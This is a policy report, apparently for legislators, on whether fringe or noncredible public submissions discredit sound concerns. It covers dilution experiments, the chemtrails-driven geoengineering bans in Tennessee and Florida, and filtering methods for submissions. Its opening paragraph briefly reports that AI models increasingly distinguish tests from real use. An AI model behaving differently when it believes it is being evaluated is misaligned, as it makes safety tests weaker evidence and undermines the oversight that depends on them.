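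Test results are useful only if members know who ran the tests and under what conditions. The international panel reported that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. In Britain, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the law on AI, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of required safety evidence before a release. Without these safeguards, members who ask a company for its results cannot tell what it has left out.

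Incident records have the same weakness. Orr told the Australian committee that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but the committee could not verify it. A duty to report incidents helps only if the law defines them broadly enough. SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires an injury, a death or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A useful register would include near misses, as aviation's does.

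Witnesses should also state how uncertain they are, though a single probability can mislead. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% when respondents were asked only about a catastrophe caused by humans failing to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be likelier than a catastrophe from any cause. Different respondents answered each version, and few probably had a firm figure in mind. Members would learn more by asking both believers and sceptics what they expect to see within a year and what result would change their minds. The standing committee that Australian members have recommended could call the same witnesses back and compare their answers with events.

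## Whether noncredible input discredits sound concerns

Noncredible input could harm sound concerns in three ways. It could dilute them, if weak arguments lower the weight that readers give to strong ones. It could taint them by association, if readers judge a sound concern by its worst advocates. It could also crowd them out by using up staff time and hearing slots. People more often complain of such harm from fringe claims, but Darcie Newland objected to a credible one when she complained that talk of machines escaping control distracted Australian members of parliament from existing abuse. Noncredible input may also help sound concerns through a contrast effect, in which an extreme position makes a moderate one look reasonable.

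### Dilution

*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes a 1981 experiment in which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley demonstrated the dilution effect by asking people to predict a student's grades. People told only that he studied 3 hours a week predicted grades well below average, while those told only that he studied 31 hours predicted grades well above it. Others who also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, predicted grades closer to the average.

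Relevant but weak arguments can do the same, and they are closer to what a committee faces. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans. US drug commercials list serious side effects, such as stroke, alongside minor ones, such as a dry mouth. In the first experiment, 804 people heard a real antidepressant commercial. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the rest heard a version without the three seconds that named three minor side effects. Those who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe overall.

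Pooled over the experiments, the difference in severity ratings was 0.285 of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who learned only of the serious side effects would give the more severe rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the minor ones made no difference. In at least three of the experiments, the groups did not differ significantly in how attractive they found the drug, so a change in how severe people judge the side effects to be may not change whether they choose the drug.

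Sivanathan and Kakkar think people average the items on a list when they should be adding them up. They tested this by printing the serious side effects in larger, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, and the dilution disappeared.

Legislators, unlike these volunteers, have to justify their decisions. Tetlock and Boettger tested whether having to justify a judgment protects against dilution. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades. They told half to expect a recorded interview about how people use information to make such predictions, and promised the other half confidentiality. The table shows how far the predictions were, on average, from 3.0, the grade the researchers told participants to predict if they had no useful information.

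| What the undergraduates learned | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and conflicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours of study and more evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant details pulled the accountable group's predictions about four-fifths of the way back to the average, and the other group's a little under half. A second task, judging whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave much the same result. The accountable students made bolder predictions when the extra evidence supported them, so they were not simply playing safe. They tried harder to use all the information, and some found meaning in details that had none. One decided that the student's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his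 grades.

Each condition had only ten students. Researchers also still disagree about why dilution happens. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details weaken a prediction only when they make the person seem less typical of a category, and can strengthen it when they make the person seem more typical. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence wrongly. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, dilution happens partly because people normally assume that what they are told is relevant.

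### Association and contrast

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that could have shown either association or contrast. The 2,772 participants read about one campaign group, whose demands and methods varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description was the same for everybody. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. In the climate change experiment, it either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

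People who had read about the violent methods supported the moderate group slightly more. The gain was about 0.14 of a standard deviation in both experiments, half the size of the dilution effect in the drug advertisements. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell by about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose.

Extreme demands made much less difference than extreme methods. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Which demand it made had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. Most noncredible input to legislatures consists of extreme claims or demands, not extreme methods, so the experiments give little reason to expect that it helps or harms moderate campaigners. Simpson and colleagues also did not vary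 whether a group's factual claims were true.

The design also favoured contrast, as they acknowledge, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. With a longer gap, or an opponent who treated both groups as a single movement, the bad impression might have spread to the moderates. Willer and Feinberg also ran six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Both findings can hold if extreme protest hurts the protesters and their cause, while a separately named group can gain by comparison. The effect on legislators would then depend largely on whether they can tell the groups apart.

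### Crowding out

Hours and submissions are easy to count, but it is difficult to show what a committee would have done with the time it lost. The New South Wales committee that sampled its submissions on abortion left most of them unread, but that backlog came from sincere letters of opinion. Staff lost time because there were so many submissions, whether or not they contained false claims.

The staff time needed also depends on the kind of submission. Twenty long submissions written with a chatbot, each with references to check, could take longer to review than thousands of identical letters. This is an inference from how staff work, since nobody in these cases timed them.

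### From the laboratory to the committee

The experiments on dilution and contrast used students and online volunteers, not legislators or their staff. Kreps and Kriner's experiment on American state legislators did not test whether a poor letter changes how a legislator treats a good one.

Dilution is most likely when readers have to combine a mixed set of items into one overall judgement, such as how dangerous a drug is. A committee asking whether 5G is safe is in a similar position. But if it asks whether Queensland's transport department needs more than five business days to object to an antenna, letters about cancer have no obvious bearing on the answer. How a committee frames its questions may therefore matter as much as the quality of the submissions it receives.

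Committee members also know that anyone can write in, so they have less reason than an experimental volunteer to assume that every item is relevant. A staff summary could bring that assumption back, because members expect staff to have left out what doesn't matter. Tetlock and Boettger's students were accountable to an interviewer whose views they did not know, but members usually know what their party and voters want to hear. A member who has already taken a side may not make the students' extra effort to use every detail.

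Researchers could test this directly by giving committee staff the same sound submission in two bundles, one full of fringe letters and one without them, and checking whether staff include the submission in their summary. Until then, the laboratory results suggest that dilution in a committee is possible and probably modest, but we can't estimate its size from them.

### Chemtrails and solar geoengineering

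Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a small share of sunlight back into space. The best-known method, putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, imitates volcanic eruptions such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for roughly two years. No one is doing this on a scale that would affect the climate. Cloud seeding is much older and more local. Operators release silver iodide into particular clouds to increase rain or reduce hail.

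There are serious objections to solar geoengineering. It would leave carbon dioxide in the air and do nothing about ocean acidification, and temperatures could jump if a long programme suddenly stopped. According to Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, no US federal agency clearly has the power to regulate it, although at least one start-up has already released sulphur dioxide. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind.

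The chemtrails theory is a fringe claim that the government or a hidden organisation is spraying the population with toxic chemicals, visible as the white trails behind aircraft. The trails are condensed water vapour.

#### How many people believe it

*Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media* (Tingley and Wagner, 2017) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans from autumn 2016. Nine per cent called the chemtrails theory completely true, 19% called it somewhat true, and a quarter were unsure. After the unsure gave a best guess, the shares answering "completely true" and "somewhat true" rose to 10% and 29%. Belief did not differ significantly by party.

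Tingley and Wagner concluded that between 30% and 40% of the public believe some version of the theory. That range includes everyone who answered "somewhat true", even people who had first said they did not know. The question also came after ten minutes on solar geoengineering, which could have made a secret spraying programme sound more plausible. About 10% is a safer figure for firm belief.

One study used software to classify more than five million social media posts from 2008 to 2017. The software labelled 61% as conspiracy posts, 8% as critical of geoengineering for other reasons, 6% as neutral reports and under 1% as favourable. The rest were off topic. But two of the eleven search terms were "chemtrails" and "HAARP", the name of a research programme that features in the conspiracy theory, so the sample was skewed towards conspiracy posts.

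Tingley and Wagner wrote that the theory makes rational conversation about solar geoengineering harder. That is plausible, but they measured how common the theory was, not its effect on other people's conversations. Debnath, Reiner and colleagues (2023) addressed the question more directly in *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*. They analysed the tone of online posts and concluded that conspiracy theories increase public negativity towards the technology. Posts can show that the two occur together, but general distrust of government could easily cause both.

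#### Tennessee's ban

In January 2024, Tennessee Senator Steve Southerland and Representative Monty Fritts, both Republicans, introduced a bill against weather and climate intervention. A group formed to oppose vaccine mandates had prompted the bill, according to LPM's *They see the streaks in the skies* (2025). The social scientist Holly Buck told LPM that many activists who turned to geoengineering during the pandemic stopped using the word "chemtrails". A committee clerk who searched letters for that word would miss many of these activists' letters.

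The two sponsors described their bill differently. Fritts said it dealt only with geoengineering by the federal government and that he was not concerned about any connection with chemtrails. Southerland told a reporter that only some aircraft leave such trails, and asked whether somebody was putting toxic substances in the air, according to News From The States' *Tennessee ‘chemtrail’ bill set for House circuit described as ‘nonsense’*.

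Podsiedlik's *Fallout Over Weather Modification Bill* describes a House committee hearing in late March. Denise Sibley, a doctor from a group called Tennessee Freedom Doctors, testified that deliberate manipulation of the atmosphere causes pollution, floods, droughts and crop damage. The other witness, Augustus Doricko, founder of the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker, defended weather modification and worried that the word "weather" in the bill would threaten his business. Justin Jones, a Democratic member, asked whether climate change was the real cause of such droughts and called the conspiracy theory an insult to Tennesseans' intelligence.

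Neither witness was a climate scientist, and neither argued that outdoor releases need rules because their risks are uncertain. The bill did include that argument. In the preamble to the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024), legislators wrote that the risks of large-scale geoengineering are "currently not well understood", which is correct. They also wrote that "it is documented" that the federal government or others acting for it may conduct such experiments. Supporters cited a White House report on the subject, but the report stated that no comprehensive research programme was planned, according to State Affairs' *Clear skies ahead*.

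The Senate passed the bill by 25 votes to 6 and the House by 70 to 22. Since 1 July 2024, Tennessee has banned releasing substances into the air with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. The ban does not cover ordinary aircraft trails, because airlines do not fly to change the weather. People online soon cited the bill as proof that chemtrails exist, a claim that PolitiFact rejected in *A Tennessee bill doesn’t prove chemtrails are real* (2024). Campaigners had used the European texts on electromagnetic sensitivity in much the same way.

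#### Florida's reporting system

In 2025, Florida's legislators repealed the state's licensing system for weather modification and made the activity a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. According to a Florida Senate summary, the law creates an email address and online form for reporting suspected activity, and the environment department must investigate reports that deserve further review. Publicly owned airports must report every month on aircraft equipped for geoengineering or weather modification, or lose state money. The department also lost its authority to research weather modification.

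Florida thus gave believers in chemtrails an official reporting channel and left its staff to sort the reports. Hester and Segall report that the law had produced no documented violations, and that the department had received no weather modification applications in 68 years. They also cite an estimate that monitoring airspace under a similar Wyoming proposal would have cost that state's environment department half a million dollars a year. That is the clearest figure for crowding out in this case, though it is a forecast for a bill that did not pass.

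Other legislatures have also spent time on geoengineering. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, but only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana had enacted outright bans. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) counts 37 states, probably because it leaves out bills that deal only with cloud seeding. According to SRM360, one representative protested during the Louisiana debate that the public deserved better than talk of things that "aren't real".

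#### The effect on research

Opponents of the bans say the bans discourage research. Hester and Segall argue that some of the bills are broad enough to apply to a scientist running a climate model. Tennessee's law applies only to releases into the atmosphere, so it could not apply to modeling. But it treats an outdoor test with a few pounds of particles the same as a huge release, and their criticism is right in that respect.

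It is hard to tell whether the bans have stopped any experiments, because there were so few to stop. A list covering 2008 to 2028 has only 14 outdoor experiments, including cancelled and future ones, and researchers have completed three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. The best-known American cancellation had a different cause. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously stopped a test of spraying sea water particles to brighten clouds. The Federation, which supports such research, blames the scientists for not telling the public and local leaders well in advance. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that the bans discourage researchers from planning tests in the three states.

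#### The effect on sober concerns

People who oppose all outdoor releases got most of what they wanted in those states, partly because campaigners who believed a false claim wanted the same thing. The fringe input hardly discredited their concern. People who wanted permits, monitoring and public disclosure did worse, because a state that bans all releases has no applicants to question. The federal government provides little of this oversight. Operators must report weather modification to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency cannot refuse permission, and government auditors estimated in 2026 that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error.

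There are also signs that noncredible claims discredit sound concerns by association. Geoengineering Monitor, a site critical of the technology, says it has no connection with chemtrail claims and complains that they have distorted the meaning of "geoengineering". Wagner, in *Chemtrails Are Not the Geoengineering Debate We Should Be Having*, writes that the theory has overtaken valid concerns in some corners of society. Both are informed judgements, not measurements. In Tennessee, Scott Banbury, a lobbyist for the Sierra Club, called the bill "nonsense" and said that protecting wetlands was more important. He may have ignored the case for regulating releases because of its association with chemtrail claims, or because he thought no releases were likely soon.

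Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that The GeoFight, a group led by lawyers who claim that aircraft spray communities with toxins, is preparing to sue solar geoengineering start-ups. The lawsuit may be the next test of whether noncredible input discredits sound concerns. If a company has released particles without the consent of the people living below, those people may have a sound complaint. But the company's easiest public defence would be to talk about the lawyers' other beliefs.

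Residents of Alaska's Kenai Peninsula had a real event to complain about in the summer of 2026, when Rainmaker tested cloud seeding near the town of Homer and surprised local officials. On 20 October the borough assembly passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and obtain a permit, or face a fine. Segall praises the law in the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), though he and Hester had already argued for permits. One borough cannot show that sober concerns do better without the chemtrails theory, but this case does show that legislators can respond to public anger about secrecy by requiring disclosure.

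### The same effects in the earlier cases

The Australian inquiry into 5G looks most like a case of sound concerns being discredited by association, because it left worries about privacy unanswered along with the disputed health claims. But members took up a complaint about antennas when public bodies raised it, so they may have paid more attention to who was complaining than to who else had written in.

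Thousands of weak comments to the US communications regulator may have hidden the Interior Department's unanswered letter about birds or made it easier to ignore. But the letter came from another federal department, and the commissioners may have left it unanswered because they were unwilling to reopen the limits.

In the Council of Europe case, Jean Huss's committee unanimously adopted a draft that mixed credible and unsupported claims, which fits dilution poorly. One possible explanation is that people average arguments, so a weak claim gains from being next to a strong one. Another is that the members already agreed with Huss.

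In New Zealand, campaign letters did not stop Simon Upton, the environment commissioner, from taking up the exporters' objection about tracing modified organisms. The health committee did not act on it, but the harm that doing so would have caused the reform explains this better than the letters do. Decision-makers in several of these cases had their own reasons to reject a sound concern. Poor submissions may have given them an excuse rather than changed their minds.

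## Which ways of filtering keep input open and resist capture

No committee can read 10,000 submissions closely in the few weeks an inquiry usually allows, so staff have to filter them. Weak submissions probably do only modest harm to sound ones. Filtering can do more damage if it removes a sound concern that nobody else has raised, or if it removes such concerns more often when the sender has no organisation behind them.

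### A worked example

Suppose a committee receives 10,000 submissions, of which 50 raise a sound concern that members have not heard before. The other 9,950 repeat known points, state a preference or make false claims. A filter removes 95% of the 9,950 but also wrongly removes 20% of the 50. Members then have about 538 submissions to read, 40 of which raise a new and sound concern. That is about one in 13, compared with one in 200 before filtering.

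Most offices would be pleased with that result, even though it leaves ten sound concerns among about 9,460 rejected texts, where roughly one in 950 is worth reading.

An appeal can recover some of the ten sound submissions that the filter wrongly rejected. Suppose staff tell each rejected sender the reason and offer a second look. Five of those ten senders ask for one, and so do 4% of the other rejected senders, or about 378 people. If the second reader works independently and has the same error rates as the filter, four of the five sound submissions get through, along with about 19 others. The second reader has to read 383 appeals, and the committee ends up with 44 sound submissions among about 560. The gain depends on who appeals, and a trade association's lawyer is more likely to appeal than a pensioner who wrote about a mast. It also depends on the second reader using fresh judgement,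 because someone who applies the same rule will probably reject the same five again.

Staff can also read a random sample of the rejected submissions. A sample of 500 has only about a 42% chance of including even one of the ten lost concerns, and staff would have to read about 2,450 to raise that to 95%. Sampling works much better if they group copies first. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 submissions are identical campaign letters that contain none of the new concerns. Only the other 2,000 then go through the filter, which rejects about 1,860 of them, and a sample of 500 rejects has about a 96% chance of including a lost concern. Staff would still miss the other nine if they found only one, but they could use it to identify a mistake in the filter, such as a rule that rejects every letter containing the word "radiation", then correct the rule and run the filter again.

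None of the parliamentary rules in the earlier cases requires staff to check their rejects, so committees do not know their own error rates.

### What each filter tests

| Filter | What it tests | Whom it tends to shut out | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rules | Whether the text fits the terms of reference | People with a concern the drafters did not expect | Whoever writes the terms |
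| Identity checks | Whether the sender exists and agreed to send the text | People afraid to give their name | Anyone who can recruit many real people |
| Grouping of duplicates | Whether the text is a copy | People who added a paragraph to a template | Organisers who reword each copy |
| Credentials | The sender's training or post | Residents, patients and specialists from other fields | The profession and those who fund it |
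| Disclosure of interests | Who pays the sender | Almost nobody | Funders who work through another group |
| Expert review | Whether the evidence supports the claim | People whose concern nobody has studied yet | Whoever picks the reviewers and the question |
| Randomly chosen citizen panel | What ordinary people want once they know more | People with rare knowledge, whom a draw will almost certainly miss | Whoever picks the briefing papers and witnesses |
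| Published reply to each distinct point | Whether the committee has an answer | Nobody, since it comes after admission | Whoever decides which points are distinct |

Scope rules are most likely to exclude unexpected concerns, which an open call for submissions is best placed to find. The Australian 5G committee relaxed its rule to accept letters about health but declined to assess them. A committee that rules out a subject could forward the letters to a committee that covers it and tell the senders.

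Identity checks stop forged names, but they don't stop a company from persuading 5,000 employees to write. They also leave the pool of senders skewed, since education is one of the most consistent predictors of who takes part. In testimony to Congress, the political scientist Michael Neblo reported that about 22% of American adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Neblo (2025) put the true share at about one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity and active people are more likely to answer surveys.

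Disclosure takes little effort and shuts out very few people, since a lobbyist who names a client may still write. Members can use it to decide which claims to check against an independent source. It can fail when an intermediary stands between the funder and the letter writer. In the San Francisco Bay Area campaign, a letter writer's own declaration would not have revealed Chevron's money.

### How congressional staff weigh letters

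Staff in the US Congress filter mail largely by how it is worded and who seems to have written it. The Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* surveyed more than 300 of them in 2005. Only 3% said identical form letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, against 44% for individual letters. Half believed identical messages were sent without the knowledge or consent of the constituents named on them, and another quarter were unsure.

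Staff therefore discount most of the messages they receive. Form emails make up 70% to 90% of each member's constituent messages, according to the foundation's *Advocacy Organizations Are Focusing on Ease and Efficiency When Lobbying Congress*. Even so, 79% of the professional campaigners it polled called mass email their main way of contacting members.

Individual messages do better. In a survey that Partnership for the Public Good's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report* describes, 92% of staff said that individual emails would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. That figure is weaker than it sounds, because "some" influence can be very little and staff have a reason to say they listen. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, based on a survey of staff from 26 offices, reports that junior staff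 log most messages as for or against a bill, send a thank-you letter and seldom pass the contents on to colleagues who advise on policy. They regard much of the mail as misinformed or too late. If a letter opposing a bill mentions a fault nobody has noticed, such an office will usually just count the letter as opposition.

In the foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91% of staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% received such information frequently. A resident who lives next to an antenna is well placed to supply it. The society for people who run trade and professional associations was one of the report's two sponsors, and the foundation trains citizens in advocacy, so both had some interest in finding that well-prepared advocacy works.

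Offices also differ in what they accept. *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, a dissertation based on a survey of staff from 107 House offices, found that offices have different policies for different types of constituent mail. The same letter may therefore count in one district but not in another.

The wording of a submission is becoming a poor test of the effort behind it. About half the emails to one British Labour MP's office now involve some form of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Scully and Henderson's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (2026) describes a dispute over a go-kart track in Sydney. The track's supporters, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions, when its previous record for one application was 800. The submissions ran to 345,000 words, which the operator reckoned would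 take council staff 45 days to read.

The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports that congressional staff also use chatbots to sort constituent mail, although House guidance forbids entering constituents' information into them. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing. Chatbots probably tend to suggest people who already appear often in print, so this method could easily narrow the list to established organisations.

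### When errors favour funded senders

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional staff to imagine receiving letters about a bill and randomly varied the description of the writers. When the writers were described as employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when they were described simply as constituents and 29% when they were described as members of a non-profit citizens' group.

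Each version had only 17 to 36 respondents, and the letters were imaginary. The difference in how representative staff thought the letters were was large enough to be statistically significant even with such small groups. Staff also said they would be more likely to mention the employees' letters to their member, but that difference was not significant. A firm's employees are no more typical of a district than its other residents, and their employer may have asked them to write.

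The same survey asked indirectly about campaign money. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, and the other half saw the same list plus donors to their member's campaign. Staff reported only how many of the groups listed had given them a new perspective on a policy. Comparing the averages suggests that 45% had gained one from a donor, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly everyone.

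Such preferences can turn into capture that the overall error rate doesn't show. In the worked example, suppose that 25 of the 50 sound concerns come from senders with paid staff and 25 from people writing on their own. If the filter wrongly stops one from the first group (4%) and nine from the second (36%), the overall error rate is still 20%, but members read 24 sound concerns from funded senders and 16 from everybody else.

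The overall share of weak submissions that a filter stops can hide a similar bias. If 950 of the 9,950 weak submissions come from funded senders and the filter passes 20% of these but only 3.4% of the rest, it still stops 95% overall. A funded sender with nothing new to say is then about six times as likely to reach a member as an unfunded one. A rule that puts organisations or longer texts first may be enough to cause this, without anyone bribing or threatening staff, and the committee's agenda will drift towards the concerns of those who can pay for good drafting.

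Staff could test whether the sender's identity biases their filter by running the same text through it twice, once on a company's letterhead and once from a private address. The test takes little time, and staff don't have to agree on which submissions are sound.

### Grouping copies without losing additions

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed copied and forged comments in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). Its recommendations are about comments on proposed regulations, but most would work for a legislative committee.

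ACUS recommended a shared software tool that groups identical or nearly identical comments and has search functions to pick out what is unique in each. If a resident added a paragraph about a local antenna to a campaign's template, the tool could then find it. An agency may post one copy of each text, but it should include the copies in any total it publishes and, if it has the resources, report their number separately. It should also explain how senders can confirm that their own comment arrived. Organisers may send one comment with many signatures. New Zealand's parliament counted a party's 31,022 supporters as one, and reporting the signatures separately would have shown how many there were.

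ACUS proposed letting people ask an agency, even after the deadline, to remove or anonymise a comment that someone else submitted under their name. It also recommended a simple test to check that commenters are human, without requiring proof of identity.

Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* welcomed the ACUS draft's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but warned that the proposal might still denigrate mass comments as disruptive. The adopted text states that widespread participation, including mass comments, is not a problem in itself. A Center for Progressive Reform article, which notes that a 2014 climate rule drew more than 4 million comments, argues that agencies should take such expressions of public preference more seriously. ACUS left open how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of comments. This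 is the main question for campaigners, and each agency can still decide it without telling them.

ACUS's advice on machine-written comments is out of date. It advised agencies to flag or separate any comment they identify as computer-generated, when such text usually meant bulk automation. If half of an office's mail now involves AI, a flag no longer separates forgeries from honest letters, and a compulsory declaration of AI use has the same weakness.

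### Credentials and the tests for fringe science

Giving weight to credentials saves time, because a trained specialist is more likely than a random member of the public to be right about a technical claim. But it can also end up favoring people the gatekeepers know. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes this problem at arXiv, a website where physicists post papers before journals publish them. Since 2004, arXiv has generally required new authors to be endorsed by scientists who already post there, though a university affiliation can be enough. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends".

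The site also has a milder filter. Moderators move doubtful papers by professional physicists into a "general physics" section, which received about 30 papers a month when the specialist physics sections received about 3,500. The papers stay available, but only insiders recognize the section as a warning. The site does not explain what the section means, so a politician who downloaded a paper from that section would not know that physicists take it less seriously. A committee that grades submissions should therefore publish what the grades mean.

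The same three sociologists later proposed tests for fringe science in *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017). They start from a tension in ordinary science between deferring to what the community has established and leaving individuals free to challenge it. Scientists who work in a field learn which challenges to take seriously, a skill that outsiders lack. As a substitute for that skill, the tests let policymakers assess how a community behaves rather than whether its claims are true. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. At two, speakers shared little except their opposition to mainstream physics, while the third brought together supporters of a single theory.

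The table applies the six warning signs to two claims from the earlier cases.

| Warning sign | What it means | Electromagnetic sensitivity | Chemtrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed debate | Specialists once argued about the claim and have moved on | Partly: most think the trials have settled it, but reviewers returned to it in 2024 | No: specialists never had a serious debate |
| Neglect of collective scrutiny | Individual insight counts and the community's checks do not | Mostly no: its researchers publish in journals and dispute reviews there | Yes: supporters offer no shared way to test the claim |
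| Opposition as the main aim | The group exists to attack mainstream findings | Mostly no: opposition to exposure limits follows from the claim | Largely yes: the claim is mainly about official deceit |
| Revolutionary intent | The group wants to change what counts as evidence | Partly: some supporters put sufferers' accounts above blind trials | Yes: a trail seen from the ground counts as proof |
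| Breach of scientific norms | For example, somebody pays for research in order to create doubt | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |
| Aim outside science | The group wants to persuade the public, not specialists | No for the researchers, yes for some campaigners | Yes |

On chemtrails, the tests give the same answer as the physical evidence, but a clerk would hardly have needed the tests to reach it. On electromagnetic sensitivity, the tests give only a mild warning, although the blind trials are strong evidence against the claimed cause. The researchers who defend that cause mostly behave as scientists do, so the tests cannot detect that they are probably wrong.

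Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not settle cases in the "marshy ground", where respectable and dismissed work overlap. Many disputes about technology risk fall there. The tests also describe groups, so they are a poor guide to judging a single letter. Campaign letters to the Australian 5G inquiry, for example, made a sound complaint about planning rules alongside the health claims.

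Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, objects to the test of lapsed debate. A naturalist proposed in 1859 that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and a famous biologist dismissed the idea in *Nature* twenty years later. In 1966 two researchers changed the magnetic field around European robins and found that the birds changed direction to match. Geologists published little on continental drift between 1930 and 1960 but accepted it around 1967. Anyone applying the test in 1950 would have rejected both ideas. A credentials filter would also have excluded continental drift, because Alfred Wegener, who proposed it, was a meteorologist with a degree in astronomy.

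Research funded to create doubt can pass the same tests. Gradowski cites a review by Harvard researchers, funded by the sugar industry, that blamed heart disease on saturated fat and helped stall research on sugar for nearly half a century. Collins and colleagues would class such research, like the doubt that tobacco and oil companies paid for, as a breach of scientific norms. But that test works only after someone discovers the payment. Until then, the review looks like ordinary mainstream science by people with excellent credentials.

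Gradowski's examples are mostly theories that won in the end, and most fringe theories have not. Gradowski attributes some of the failures to scientists' hostility, which is hard to test. Acting on a fringe theory can also kill people. By mainstream accounts, hundreds of thousands of South Africans might have lived if their government had not entertained the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Gradowski's modest definition of tolerance, however, requires at least that people not obstruct research on an idea they reject. A committee can meet that standard by keeping a fringe submission on the record, even if it declines to base a law on it. The warning signs can help the committee decide what to read first and when to ask for more evidence, but they are too unreliable to justify rejecting a submission.

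### Expert review and parliamentary research offices

Expert review is the only filter in the comparison that tests the claim itself. But it is easy to steer by choosing the reviewers, as New Hampshire's commission on 5G showed, or by setting the rules for the literature search, as Oregon's review showed. A research office that serves the whole legislature makes this harder.

The German Bundestag has had such an office since 1990. Researchers from an institute in Karlsruhe run it, and members from all the parliamentary groups help choose its subjects, so a single party or ministry cannot easily order a convenient answer. The office usually commissions outside specialists to write background papers, which its staff turn into a report. In 2023 the Bundestag published the office's study of the possible health effects of radiofrequency fields. Broadly, the office treated harm below the exposure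 limits as unproven and some questions as open.

The members of the Australian 5G inquiry had no comparable office and relied on the radiation agency. Research offices are slow, though, and can take on only a few subjects. The choice of subjects is itself a filter, which favours concerns that already interest politicians. A committee could reduce that bias by sending the office any factual point that several unconnected submissions raise, along with the studies people have sent in.

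### Randomly chosen citizen panels

The main protection a citizen panel offers against capture is random selection, because a campaign that can send 20,000 letters still cannot get its supporters drawn by lot. Denmark's technology board, which the Danish parliament set up in the 1980s, developed an early version of the panel called the consensus conference. About fifteen lay people studied a subject, questioned experts in public and wrote a report for politicians. The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. The organisers chose volunteers for a mix of backgrounds. Later citizens' assemblies in other countries have usually started from a random draw.

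Self-selection returns when people decline invitations. If organisers invite 10,000 people and 400 accept, they can choose 50 who match the population in age, sex, region and education, but all 50 will still be people willing to give up several weekends. Ohio State University reports a 2025 survey in which over 70% of Americans said they would like to help decide which local programmes get federal money, but far fewer would probably turn up.

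A panel is also unlikely to turn up rare information. In a country of five million, an engineer who has noticed a fault has a one in 100,000 chance of a seat on a panel of 50. Panels are much better at judging concerns than discovering them. A panel could have told British ministers in 2003 how much contamination of neighbouring fields people would accept and who should pay for it, but it could not have measured how far pollen travels. Organisers can still influence a panel through their choice of briefing papers and witnesses, so submitters from opposing sides should each be able to nominate some of the papers and witnesses.

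### A published reply to each distinct point

A legislature can also keep its filters light and answer the input it receives. Staff list each distinct point once, with the numbers of the submissions that raise it, the committee's answer, and the evidence that would change that answer. Each point gets one reply however many people made it, as under the test that US courts apply to agencies. A committee could adopt this practice by changing its own rules.

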